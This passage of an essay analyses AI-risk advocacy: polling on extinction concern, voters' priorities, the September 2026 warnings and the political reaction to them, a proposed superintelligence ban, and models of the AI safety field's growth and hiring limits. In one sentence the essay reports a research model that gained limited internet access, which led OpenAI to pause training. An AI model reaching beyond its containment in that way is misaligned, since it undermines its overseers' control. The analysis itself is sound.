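80,000 Hours says that even at 1/300 the videos compare well with other programmes it thinks worthwhile. That may be a good enough reason for it to make more of them. But a range whose top is a hundred times its bottom is too wide to help anyone choose between a video and, say, six months of an alignment researcher's salary, particularly when nobody knows what an hour of reading achieves either. The team said it had no good data on who was watching or whether they behaved differently afterwards, and that it wanted viewers to do something but wasn't sure what.

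These costs and the Observatory's results are not enough to establish what it costs to change someone's mind. The *AI 2027* video cost about 1.8 cents per view. If 22% of views produced a lasting change of mind, each convert cost about 8 cents and the video convinced almost two million people, which is hard to believe. The Observatory's volunteers had agreed to take in the whole item, whereas the average YouTube viewer left before a third of the video was over, and many had presumably clicked because they were already worried. At 1%, each convert would cost $1.80, which would still be cheap if converts acted on their new beliefs but expensive if they only answered a survey differently.

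80,000 Hours could test whether the *AI 2027* video changes what people believe and do. It could pay 1,000 strangers $10 each, show the video to half of them, and a month later ask all of them to name three possible causes of extinction and say whether they had contacted a politician. The payments would total $10,000, about 6% of what the video cost to make.

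## Whether public concern turns into political action

Few of the Americans who expect AI to wipe out humanity treat it as one of the country's main problems. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters by the political magazine The Argument, conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In it, 27% said AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Of all respondents, 25% expected extinction but did not name AI, so about 2% did both.

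Those figures imply that about 7% of the voters who expected extinction put AI in their top two issues (2 out of 27), compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 out of 73). Because of rounding, the first figure could be as high as 11%. Even so, expecting AI to kill everyone seems to have made voters only slightly more likely to treat it as a priority. Roughly two-thirds of those who did prioritize AI hadn't said that extinction was likely, and presumably cared about something else, such as jobs.

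### Why people agree but don't act

The main obstacle to turning public concern about AI into law is that voters rank other issues higher. People can tell a pollster that AI may destroy humanity without giving up any other concern, but when they name their top issues, AI can only move up if something else moves down. In Puck's *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 46% of voters named the cost of living as the biggest or second biggest issue facing the country, and 4% named AI. Even the environment and climate change, which campaigners have publicised for decades, reached only 6%.

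People who answer this way may be sincere. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will kill everyone in her lifetime, and knows that her rent is going up next month. The candidates for her seat disagree about rent and never mention AI. It makes sense for her to vote on rent, even though extinction would be far worse, because rent is the only one of the two her vote can affect. Many Americans are in roughly this position. Pew Research Center (2026) found in July that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy.

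Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until people see it in their own lives. His survey offers some support, since voters opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI. Another obstacle is competition from other news. techyes' *Ai midterm elections data centers jobs* (2026) quotes Alec Tyson, the lead pollster at Ipsos Public Affairs, who thinks that people have room for only a few top issues and that a new one has to be "pretty acute or powerful" to break in during such a busy period.

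In April 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) recorded which three issues senior congressional staffers expected to matter most to midterm voters. Inflation and the cost of living got 93%, while AI and data centres together got 6%, with little difference between the parties. Legislators who hear this from their staff have little reason to fear losing their seats over AI.

But rankings can change quickly. In January 2026, Blue Rose Research (2026) placed AI 29th of 39 issues in importance, though it had risen more than any other over the previous year. Jain compares AI with abortion. Overturning Roe v. Wade, the ruling that had protected abortion rights, was always unpopular, but polls didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned the ruling in 2022. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that AI will have a similar political effect only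 after a crisis.

If Yudkowsky is right that the first serious failure would kill everyone, political action can't wait for that crisis. People who expect smaller disasters first have more reason to be patient. For them, a campaign that leaves AI at 4% could still be worthwhile if it affects what people demand after a disaster moves AI to the top of their concerns.

### The warnings of September 2026

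No such disaster happened in September 2026. The closest substitute was a week in which insiders, company chiefs and politicians all discussed extinction.

Coxon, who was 27, had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He resigned on 8 September and said he was leaving the industry. Stanciuc stresses that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate given the pressure on them, rather than fake. Coxon thought his colleagues could see the danger and carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster. He also thought private companies shouldn't make such a decision alone.

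Hubinger agreed with him the next day, adding that Anthropic still had no plan for aligning superintelligence and no clear prospect of getting one. He put the chance of extinction at more than 10% within "the next decade", which runs to 2036. Some headlines gave the date as 2030, perhaps because Coxon had written "by the end of the decade".

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing for limits on how fast AI's capabilities grow. According to SmarterArticles, his main rivals endorsed it within days. Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct. Altman went further and said OpenAI would match Anthropic's first commitment.

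Researchers had resigned over safety before without causing anything like this. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, the AI researcher Lambert (2026) thinks the public had become more receptive to such warnings during 2026, as AI solved a famous mathematical problem and caused a serious security incident. Coxon had also arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before he posted, and Lambert suspects that he asked AI safety groups to spread the word. Lambert calls this "opportunistic media coordination" rather than a mass political campaign, and believes that nobody involved expected it to spread so far. He considers human extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, so he has no obvious reason to favor the campaigners.

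If Lambert is right, campaigns can do little to create such a moment but may be able to use one. That gives donors some reason to keep a few experienced groups going through the quiet years, but less reason to expect that doubling their spending would produce twice as many such moments.

President Trump was not persuaded. When reporters in Dallas asked him on 11 September whether he had concerns about extinction, he said his only concern was failing to win at AI. Three days later he wrote that the claim that AI would take over the world "is a Hoax" and named himself the nation's "Hoax Buster", according to Raw Story's *Trump crowns himself 'hoax buster' in cryptic post spree downplaying AI apocalypse* (2026). In another post he argued that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president (The News International, *Trump says AI fears are a 'sick conspiracy'*, 2026). By 21 September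 he was promising to press on towards superintelligence (Raw Story, *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings*, 2026).

This is the closest a warning has come so far to provoking a government into racing. But Trump gave the same reason before and after the warnings, which was to beat rivals, and a promise to go faster isn't evidence that anyone did. The more likely harm is that he has now taken a very public position that would be embarrassing to reverse.

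### What the polls show

Two polls about AI destroying humanity may not be directly comparable because their questions differed. In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 adults for Yahoo News how likely this was, and 53% said "somewhat" or "very" likely. Between 13 and 15 September 2026, Public First asked 2,064 adults for POLITICO how great a risk there was that advanced AI would someday destroy humanity, and 63% saw at least a moderate risk. SmarterArticles cites both results and concludes that belief "rose on cue".

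The polls can't show that, because a person can see a moderate risk of something without thinking it likely. In the POLITICO poll, 17% thought the destruction of humanity almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Belief rose by ten points if all three groups count as thinking it likely, but fell by 16 points, to 37%, if only the first two do. The wording of a question can affect the results more than events do. The Argument's survey, taken midway between these two, found 27%, and it is very unlikely that fear of AI halved over the winter and then doubled over the summer.

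Asking the same question over time is a better test. Since 2023 YouGov has asked Americans how concerned they are that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". The table shows the share who were very or somewhat concerned.

| Date of survey | Concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

The first figure is the most reliable because YouGov (2023) surveyed 20,810 people, more than ten times as many as in its November 2023 survey. MarketingProfs reported the figure for late 2024, and YouGov (2025) published the last two.

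Concern fell by about ten points during the first year and a half of organised campaigning, and by June 2025 it had not quite returned to its starting level. The early figure may have been unusually high, because in April 2023 ChatGPT was new and the open letter had just been in the news. Over the same period, the Existential Risk Observatory found slightly more people naming AI unprompted as a cause of extinction. Perhaps the idea was becoming more familiar but less frightening. Even in April 2023, a follow-up YouGov poll found at least four other possible causes of extinction that concerned more Americans than AI did.

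By September 2026, public concern had split along political lines. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned had risen from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives had barely changed, from 45% to 44%. The latest survey may predate Coxon's resignation, so it is poor evidence of his effect, but it is much better evidence of the party divide that campaigners dread. Politicians on both sides responded to Coxon, but their voters' views were already diverging.

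A poll taken just after Trump's posts, between 18 and 21 September, supports this: 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, against 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). The question covered all of AI's risks, and a single survey can't show whether Trump widened the gap or spoke for people who already agreed with him.

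Other autumn polls found widespread unease about AI and support for mild remedies. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Bull (2026) reports that 64% hold that view. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. But respondents were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI threatening humanity by itself. Some may therefore support safety standards because of fraud and cyberattacks, which most legislators will find easier to discuss than a threat to human survival.

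In a POLITICO poll, 48% agreed that AI was "good enough" and companies should pause, while 31% wanted development to continue. In the same month, CBS News found that people preferred slowing AI to stopping it, so some of the 48% might have chosen a slowdown if the POLITICO poll had offered one.

None of this made AI Americans' top issue. Inflation had held that place for four years, and the share of Americans who named it reached a new high in early October, according to YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026). At the end of the month, the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led voters' priorities in a Gallup poll (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*).

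A Chapman University survey shows how much people's fears can differ from their priorities. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that Americans were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of not having enough money for the future. Yet prices, which people notice every week, still dominated their answers about what mattered to the country. The most useful test of Coxon's effect would be to ask voters the questions from The Argument and Puck again, with the same wording, and see whether the 6% and the 4% had grown.

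### Marches, messages and votes

SmarterArticles sums up the public's response to the September warnings as "Nothing happened." Its main evidence is a march on 28 February 2026, when about 300 people walked through King's Cross in London, from OpenAI's office past those of Google DeepMind and Meta. PauseAI, which organised the march with another group, Pull the Plug, called it the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety.

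The march drew 300 people, about one Londoner in 30,000, which is a tiny share compared with the majorities in the polls. But it took place six months before Coxon resigned, so its turnout doesn't show how people responded to him. The trend is also more encouraging than the total. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI UK, said that each of the group's protests was bigger than the last, and 300 is several times the 25 to 40 people that an organiser in San Francisco had reported in 2025. These protests are still far smaller than the ones that frighten governments.

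SmarterArticles also points out that AI was not among the 16 domestic worries in a March 2026 Gallup survey, but respondents could not choose an option that wasn't listed. Surveys that did list AI, such as Puck's, are better evidence, and they also show it near the bottom of people's concerns.

Donations are also hard to interpret. MIRI's fundraiser fell well short of its target just after its book became a bestseller. But the fundraiser closed eight months before the September warnings, and one organisation's fundraising is a poor guide to what the public would give.

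Letters to politicians have achieved more relative to how many were sent. ControlAI says that, besides its British supporters, more than 30 Canadian lawmakers back its campaign, and that it has briefed the British prime minister's office. It partly credits the messages that legislators received. ControlAI had published these figures by August 2026, so it reached them without needing Coxon or needing AI to be a top issue for voters.

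Legislators can agree without acting as easily as voters can, though. Signing a statement takes an MP an afternoon at most. Voting against her own party for a superintelligence ban, or giving up a bill she cares about to get one, would be much harder. ControlAI has counted the lawmakers who will sign a statement, but the government's refusal to support a British bill suggests that too few have been ready to take those harder steps.

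The American midterm elections in November were a bigger test. Republicans lost less than two months after their president called the danger a hoax, but it would be a mistake to read the result as a verdict on superintelligence. PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) describes voters as exhausted and exasperated by Trump in general, and PBS News found most of them concerned about petrol and grocery prices.

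Data centres were the part of AI that voters could most easily oppose. Big majorities told exit pollsters that they didn't want one built in their community (CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026)). A planned data centre has an address, a planning meeting and a council that can reject it. Extinction risk has none of these, so a campaign about it has to give voters something similarly specific to act on, such as a named bill and a legislator who might change her mind.

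### Laws and company practice

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Sanders and Casar, would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence, and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules and begun reviewing models. Companies that broke the ban would face what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty", and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison, similar to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The United States would also seek international agreements to stop superintelligence everywhere.

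The bill defines superintelligence to include any system that can match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. That is much closer to AGI than to AI far beyond human ability, and a court might decide that some existing systems qualify. The definition also covers systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. Campaigners may welcome such a broad definition, but opponents can easily argue that it would ban useful products.

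In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) gave the bill long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. Some employees of the companies it would restrict have endorsed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, also wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were mandatory safeguards and testing, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). The EU called for global rules in the week Coxon resigned, according to Constantin's *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (2026).

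The dates and stated reasons suggest that not everything that happened that autumn was due to Coxon or the public alarm that followed.

| Step | Date in 2026 | Immediate cause | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar bill | Announced 3 September, unveiled 23 September | A string of AI-powered cyberattacks | Not law |
| Company chiefs' support for pacing | From 12 September | Amodei's essay, four days after Coxon resigned | Voluntary |
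| OpenAI's pause in training its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A research model gained limited internet access | Over, with tighter containment |

Sanders and Casar announced their plan five days before Coxon resigned (Dahlkamp and Brugger, 2026, *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence*). Coxon's warning gave the bill a larger audience when they unveiled it, but it can't have been the reason they wrote it. Both men already had complaints about the industry. Sanders was the first member of Congress to call for a halt to building data centres, and Casar had urged Democrats to become "AI populists" who side with workers against billionaires. That message may attract voters who would never campaign about extinction, but it will also make Republicans more suspicious of the cause.

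OpenAI says it paused because of the incident with the research model, and it had already announced a two-week pause in some of its training on 18 August. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access. The pause looks like exactly what protesters had demanded, and it came less than two weeks after the warnings. Public attention may have made the company more careful about how it responded, but the security failure is enough to explain the pause. The pause also shows that a leading developer can stop for eleven days when it sees a reason to.

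Of all the steps, public pressure could most plausibly have caused the chiefs' support for pacing. But Amodei had warned about the danger for years, and the pressure he faced that week came partly from his own staff. POLITICO's pollsters didn't begin their interviews until the day after his essay appeared, so he wasn't responding to their results. Cappelletti also notes that Amodei, Altman and Musk disagreed with Trump about government oversight, as one would expect if they were willing to accept rules that also bind their competitors. Until such rules exist, each company can abandon its commitment as soon as it thinks a rival has done so.

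If the Sanders–Casar bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The Republicans' losses should make the new Congress more likely to support it. But Trump could veto the bill until he leaves office in January 2029, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. That would require many Republican votes, and Republican voters have grown no more worried since 2023.

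## How a growing community changes the value of more advocacy

Far more people study AGI risk or warn the public about it now than in March 2023, when the open letter appeared. This growth could make an additional advocate less useful, because others are already giving interviews and briefing senators. It could also make an additional advocate more useful if each supporter brings in others or a bill is only a few votes short. Which effect is stronger depends on how the movement grows and how much time is left.

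### Awareness and inclination

Research on the growth of effective altruism is helpful here. In *How valuable is movement growth?*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) asked how effective altruists should divide their effort between doing good directly and persuading others to join them. He describes people by their awareness, which is how much they know about the movement, and their inclination, which is how favourably they view it or would view it if they knew more. The movement consists of people who are high on both.

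People mostly change by learning more, and may become a little friendlier or more hostile as they do. Members spread awareness, while well-informed friends and enemies of the movement pull other people's inclination up or down. Cotton-Barratt sees four ways this can end:

| Outcome | What happens | His example |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | The movement gets big enough to do all the useful work, and members drift away | Fundraising for a specific project |
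| Collapse | People turn against the movement or lose interest, and it shrinks | Marxism |
| Controversy | Almost everyone knows about it, but only some support it and many don't | Abortion |
| Acceptance | Almost everyone knows about it and agrees | Ending the use of lead in consumer products |

Controversy can turn into acceptance if it lasts long enough, as it did with the abolition of slavery.

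Cotton-Barratt calls raising awareness "publicity" and uses "advocacy" much more narrowly than usual, to mean only improving inclination. A stunt that makes the news is publicity, while a persuasive opinion piece is mostly advocacy. If a movement is heading for saturation or acceptance, campaigners can't change its final size, only how soon it gets there, so publicity is usually the better choice. If it is heading for controversy, its final size depends on what people who know about it think of it, so advocacy matters more.

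AGI risk seems likely to become controversial, since most Americans have heard the basic claim and liberals and conservatives increasingly disagree about it. Cotton-Barratt thinks it is especially important to avoid making enemies when success depends on political consensus, as it would for a ban on superintelligence. By his reasoning, campaigners should now care less about how many people they reach and more about the impression they leave.

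But Cotton-Barratt admits that awareness and inclination can't distinguish a warm supporter who does nothing from someone with mixed feelings who works hard, and most people who expect extinction seem to be the first kind. A campaign could therefore raise both without adding anyone to the movement.

Campaigners could also attract more people by dropping their least popular ideas. Cotton-Barratt thinks this can work very well but warns that the bigger movement may be worth less. MIRI refuses to soften its message for a similar reason.

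### What one recruit is worth

Suppose a movement will eventually reach a fixed size, and a campaigner brings in one extra member today. Cotton-Barratt assumes that this moves all of the movement's future growth slightly earlier.

If all the growth came a whole year earlier, the movement would have in each future year the members it would otherwise have had a year later. The extra members in any year would equal one year's growth. Adding these up until growth stops gives the eventual size minus the current size. One recruit brings the growth forward by much less than a year: if 100 people join each year, by a hundredth of a year. So:

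Extra person-years per recruit = (eventual size − current size) ÷ growth per year

In Cotton-Barratt's example, a movement of 10,000 people gains 10 a day and will eventually reach 100,000. It gains 3,650 people a year, so persuading one person to join does as much good as working on the problem for about 25 years (90,000 ÷ 3,650).

The result depends heavily on the movement's eventual size, which nobody knows. A recruit to the same movement is worth less than 3 person-years if it stops at 20,000 members, but more than 2,500 if it reaches 10 million. The formula is also unreliable for a movement that has almost stopped growing, because dividing by a tiny number gives each recruit a huge value, when slow growth probably means that members aren't bringing in anyone else.

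Cotton-Barratt acknowledges this assumption. If people join mainly because of outside events, such as a new technology, one more member today does little to speed up later growth. He would also cut the estimate by up to a factor of ten for outreach that only signs up people who were about to join anyway, because it doesn't interest the people who might join after them.

His second example shows how recruiting can do harm. The movement again has 10,000 members and gains 10 a day, but it is heading for controversy and will eventually have a million members. A campaigner can recruit 300 people at once, equal to a month's growth, but doing so permanently puts off 1% of the people who might have joined. That 1% is 10,000 people at the movement's final size, though it is only 100 at the current size, which makes the campaign look worthwhile. By reaching full size a month early, the movement gains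 about 81,000 person-years of work, but it loses 200,000 by doing without 10,000 people for the next twenty years.

The loss takes decades to build up, though. At 10 recruits a day, the movement would have about 28,000 members after five years, and 1% of that is fewer than 300. A campaigner who expects AGI within five years has much less reason to avoid controversy than one who expects it in 2060, unless the controversy also makes a law harder to pass.

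Small improvements in inclination can matter just as much over the long run. Cotton-Barratt imagines a billion people whose inclination follows a bell curve. If everyone at least 3.8 standard deviations above the average joins, the movement ends up with about 72,000 members. If 3.7 is enough, it gains another 35,000. He also estimated that, for effective altruism as it was in 2015, a new member was worth about $300,000 of direct work and a noticeable improvement in one person's opinion about $150,000, but he said the numbers were "basically pulled out of my head".

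In a 2017 foreword, Cotton-Barratt added a drawback of growth that he had left out. Members of a bigger movement have to spend more effort communicating and coordinating with each other. Among 400 people there are about 80,000 possible pairs, and among 1,100 there are about 600,000. A movement that doubles in size may therefore become much less than twice as valuable. He thinks the ideal community for some problems might be quite small, with as many as possible of the people best placed to help and few others to get in their way. This applies much better to researchers than to voters, who can write to their senators without coordinating first.

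### How many people work on AI safety

McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated that the field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents (two half-time workers count as one). About 600 were doing technical research and 500 were doing other work, such as policy and advocacy. His estimate for 2022 was 400, with 300 in technical research and 100 in other work. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* for 80,000 Hours, also estimated 400, but thought the number could be anywhere from 200 to 1,000.

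Only 79 of the 1,100 worked at organisations that McAleese labels as advocacy. PauseAI, ControlAI and MIRI account for 35 of those.

McAleese looked at each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn and publications, and then made what he calls an intuitive guess. Critics pointed out that he was counting staff at AI safety organisations and so missed academics and others who do the same work under a different name, and he agreed. He may also have included some people he shouldn't have. For example, he counted 25 full-time equivalent staff at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where a member of staff thought only about a quarter of the work was relevant.

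The growth since 2022 is also smaller than it looks, because McAleese included more organisations in the later count. He estimates that technical work grew 21% a year and the rest about 30%. At those rates, the 2025 count implies about 570 people in 2022, rather than 400. One reader noticed that McAleese's revisions kept raising his figures for earlier years, and suggested that the true number of technical researchers was 50–100% higher than his latest count.

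There seems to be no comparable count for 2026, but at the same growth rates, the field would now have around 1,400 people. In March, Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. That suggests a few hundred, but she based it on a rough estimate of staffing at the AI companies, so it doesn't show that the wider field has shrunk.

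McAleese's growth rates imply about 275 recruits a year. If the field eventually reaches 10,000 people, Cotton-Barratt's formula gives 8,900 ÷ 275, or about 32 person-years per recruit. If it stops at 2,000, the formula gives 900 ÷ 275, or about 3. A comment under McAleese's post cites a ChatGPT estimate that about 3,000 researchers worked on the Human Genome Project, which gives some idea of what size might be enough. If AI safety stopped growing at 3,000 people, a recruit would be worth about 7 person-years.

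Much of that work would come late. If the field kept gaining 275 people a year, it would take 32 years to reach 10,000, and the recruit would mean one extra worker throughout. If it grew by 25% a year instead, it would get there in about ten years, with much of the extra work in the last few. If AGI arrives by the early 2030s, most of the 32 person-years would come too late to count.

Existing members also probably don't cause most of the growth. The number of people in policy and other non-technical work began to rise faster around 2023, when ChatGPT was new and the first open letters were in the news. Existing members wrote the letters but had nothing to do with ChatGPT. If AI progress draws most people into the field, a recruit adds little beyond their own work, and even an estimate of 3 person-years could be too high.

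### Crowding and deadlines

Two simplified calculations show how much a bigger field or a deadline could matter. Both rest on assumptions chosen for illustration.

If the value of the field's work rises with the logarithm of its size, every doubling adds the same amount, and the value of one more person is inversely proportional to the number already there. Growth from 400 to 1,100 people cuts that value by 1 − 400/1,100, or 64%. Starting from the corrected figure of 570, the cut is 48%. People often assume logarithmic returns for research because researchers tend to take the most promising problems first, but nobody has shown that AI safety follows this pattern.

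There is probably more safety work to do as well. One reader of McAleese's post thought the number of researchers making AI more capable was growing by 30–40% a year, compared with 21% for technical safety researchers. If that is right, each safety researcher has more systems to study than in 2022, and adding another researcher may be almost as valuable as it was then.

Now suppose instead that recruits bring in further recruits, so that the group that starts with one person grows by 25% a year, and that any work done after AGI arrives is worthless. With T years left, the group does this much work:

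Person-years = (1.25^T − 1) ÷ ln 1.25

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and ln 1.25 is about 0.223. The last column of the table assumes that the first recruit has to train for a year before doing any work or attracting anyone else.

| Time left | Recruit's own work | Recruit and everyone who follows | The same, after a year of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5 | 9.2 | 6.5 |
| 2 years | 2 | 2.5 | 1.1 |

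With five years left, the people who follow a recruit do almost as much work as the recruit does, but with two years left they add only half a person-year. Suppose an organiser gives up a year of their own research to bring in one equally good researcher. With five years left, this is worthwhile even if the newcomer needs training, but with two it barely makes up for the lost year of research.

### Whether the field can absorb newcomers

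Recruits can't contribute much research unless somebody trains and employs them. MATS, one of the best-known training programmes, pairs about 120 people at a time with about 100 mentors. It received 2,203 applications for summer 2026 and made 126 offers, a rate of 5.7%, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026). The rate was lower for the policy and strategy track, where 17 of the 445 people who expressed interest got offers, though many of them had also applied to other tracks.

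MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022. By summer 2025 the rate had fallen to 4.3%, according to *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, a forum post by a member of its staff. The later rise to 5.7% suggests that places may have started to catch up with interest. A commenter in a forum discussion about applying to selective fellowships guessed that acceptance rates across the field had stayed about the same for two years because programmes were growing as fast as demand. The Pivotal fellowship, for example, grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. MATS has added an autumn fellowship, its third each year, and a track for people who want to found organisations or help the field grow (MATS, 2026).

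MATS mentors thought well enough of 189 applicants to rank them, and a third of those ended up on the waiting list. This suggests that MATS may be turning away people who could do the job, though a low acceptance rate alone doesn't prove it.

Finding a job after a fellowship is harder still. In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly in technical AI safety. The interviewees described a shortage of senior researchers who could supervise others. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors well, so organisations hire people who need almost no supervision, and juniors struggle to get the experience they need to become senior. Moving from one short fellowship to another also leaves people with little job security.

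Many researchers are willing to supervise, so a lack of volunteers doesn't fully explain the shortage. MATS expected to accept only 27% of the people who applied to be mentors for its winter 2026 programme, down from 100% in summer 2022. MATS doesn't think most of the applicants are the right people, or doesn't have room for them.

Publicity seems to be attracting some of the experienced people that people in the field say it needs. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 25 interviews, 18 of them with professionals trying to move into the field, who had an average of 15 years' experience. Five interviewees thought growing public discussion of AI risk was reaching people well outside the existing community. But these people often apply for jobs without success. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post, while other posts stay empty for months. One candidate went through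 eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team.

Employers and applicants explain this differently. One hiring manager said at least 20 candidates in each round immediately looked qualified, which suggests that organisations could fill more posts if they took more risks. Another organisation found that people with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials. Most of the interviewees were looking for jobs and so had reason to blame employers. Still, it is strange for employers to leave a post empty rather than risk a bad hire if they think there are only a few years left.

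Money doesn't solve the problem either. METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, had 35 staff in August 2026 and was offering salaries of up to $503,000. Its founder, Beth Barnes, said METR could raise the money to grow many times larger but couldn't find the people, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese report on a Business Insider article.

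New laws could make the shortage worse. Irwin (2026) reports in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* that a proposal in Massachusetts would give independent auditors early access to AI models and the power to question the companies, but that too few people have the skills to do this work well. Campaigners who win such a law will need researchers to carry out the audits, and METR will be trying to hire the same people.

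For research, then, who hears a warning matters more than how many people hear it. A campaign that inspires a thousand students may add very little over the next three years, while one that persuades thirty experienced engineers to retrain could let several organisations expand. AI is increasing this difference. Teichman's interviewees expected to need fewer junior technical staff within two to five years, as AI takes over more routine work, and expected judgement about which research is worth doing to become more valuable.

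### Too many researchers, too few advocates

Limits on how many new researchers the field can absorb weaken the case for campaigns aimed at students. But they give donors little reason to stop funding campaigns aimed at voters, because a supporter who writes to a senator doesn't need a mentor, a salary or a desk.

Researchers and advocates also do different work, so a surplus of one does little to relieve a shortage of the other. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that research and advocacy each have logarithmic returns. With about 600 technical researchers and 79 people at advocacy organisations, one more advocate adds more than one more researcher unless research is at least 7.6 times as important overall (600 ÷ 79). Someone who thinks only alignment research can prevent extinction might accept that ratio, but MIRI certainly wouldn't.

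However, the figure of 79 undercounts advocates because it leaves out volunteers, YouTubers, researchers who give interviews, and people like Coxon who resign and speak out. If there are 300 advocates, research needs to be only twice as important as advocacy for the next researcher to be worth as much as the next advocate.

Funders and recruits may also favour research out of habit. Some of the professionals in *New talent is coming to AI safety* complained that the field doesn't yet treat strategic communications as a job in its own right. An organisation that doesn't know it needs a press officer won't advertise for one, and a researcher may end up doing the work badly alongside their research.

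Advocacy for delaying AGI becomes more valuable as the safety field grows, because each month of delay gives more people time to work. If a law delays AGI by a month, a field of 400 people gains about 33 person-years of work, and a field of 1,100 gains about 92. The extra researchers may be less productive than the first ones, but their work still adds to the value of the delay.

Research can also help advocates. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt thought concern about existential risk was growing slowly partly because supporters could point to so little credible work on it. He concluded that doing such work and explaining why it was useful was one of the best ways to attract more support. Now that hundreds of researchers are publishing, a shortage of credible work is much less likely to be holding campaigns back.

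General warnings, on the other hand, probably have diminishing returns. Soares's talk at Harvard had the most effect on people who had heard the least about the risk, and every successful campaign leaves fewer such people. As the number of advocates grows, a new one will do more good by reaching people the others can't. In the United States, that probably means conservatives.

### When numbers matter more as they grow

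In research, each extra person tends to add less, but political support can work differently. Suppose a senator will support a bill if enough constituents write to her. Nobody knows how many letters it will take, but the most likely number is about 500. The 500th letter then has the best chance of changing her mind, while the tenth and the 2,000th almost certainly make no difference. Until the campaign reaches about 500 letters, each one is worth more than the one before.

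Campaigns about AGI still have little support. Their marches are small, and ControlAI has about 125 supporters in the British parliament, including members of the House of Lords. A bill that the government opposes would need more than 300 votes in the House of Commons. Each new supporter could therefore become more valuable as the campaigns grow. But growth could also stop short of a majority, in which case most of the effort would have achieved very little. A donor who expects that has a good reason to fund researchers, who can produce something useful without a majority.

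Thresholds also give campaigners a reason to concentrate their supporters. About 30,000 people have written to lawmakers through ControlAI. If they were spread evenly over the 435 seats in the House of Representatives and the 650 in the House of Commons, there would be fewer than 30 per seat, compared with about 600 if they were concentrated in 50 closely fought seats.

Opposition also affects a campaign's influence. Cotton-Barratt thinks a small, enthusiastic, unopposed group may influence policy more than a larger group with vocal enemies. If legislators look at the difference between the two sides, a campaign that gains 300 supporters and provokes 200 people to oppose it has a net gain of only 100. Where the supporters live and how they vote can matter even more. Sanders's bill would need many Republican votes to survive a veto, so doubling the number of activists in places that already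 elect politicians like him would do almost nothing to help it pass.

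## Psychological costs to advocates and their audiences

The estimates of a recruit's value assume that the recruit keeps working. Some people burn out and leave, and others stay but lose part of each week to worry. Warnings also distress some of the people who hear them, most of whom will never work on AI. Campaigns may still be worthwhile, but their budgets leave out these harms, and researchers considering giving talks about extinction should know about them before starting.

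### How worry wears people down

Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours spoke to therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risks, then interviewed Spencer Greenberg, founder of the self-improvement website Clearer Thinking. Rodriguez felt a high when she first became convinced of the risks, because she had learned something important that few people took seriously. Her conversations with the therapists suggested that this was common. Some of the therapists' patients later live in a constant, low-grade state of emergency, compulsively checking news sites and X and feeling that they can't slow down.

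Greenberg describes this vigilance as preparation for drastic action. It helps someone escaping a fire, who needs it for a few minutes, but a person who worries about AI may stay vigilant for years. Vigilance that lasts this long harms both body and mind, and can upset digestion.

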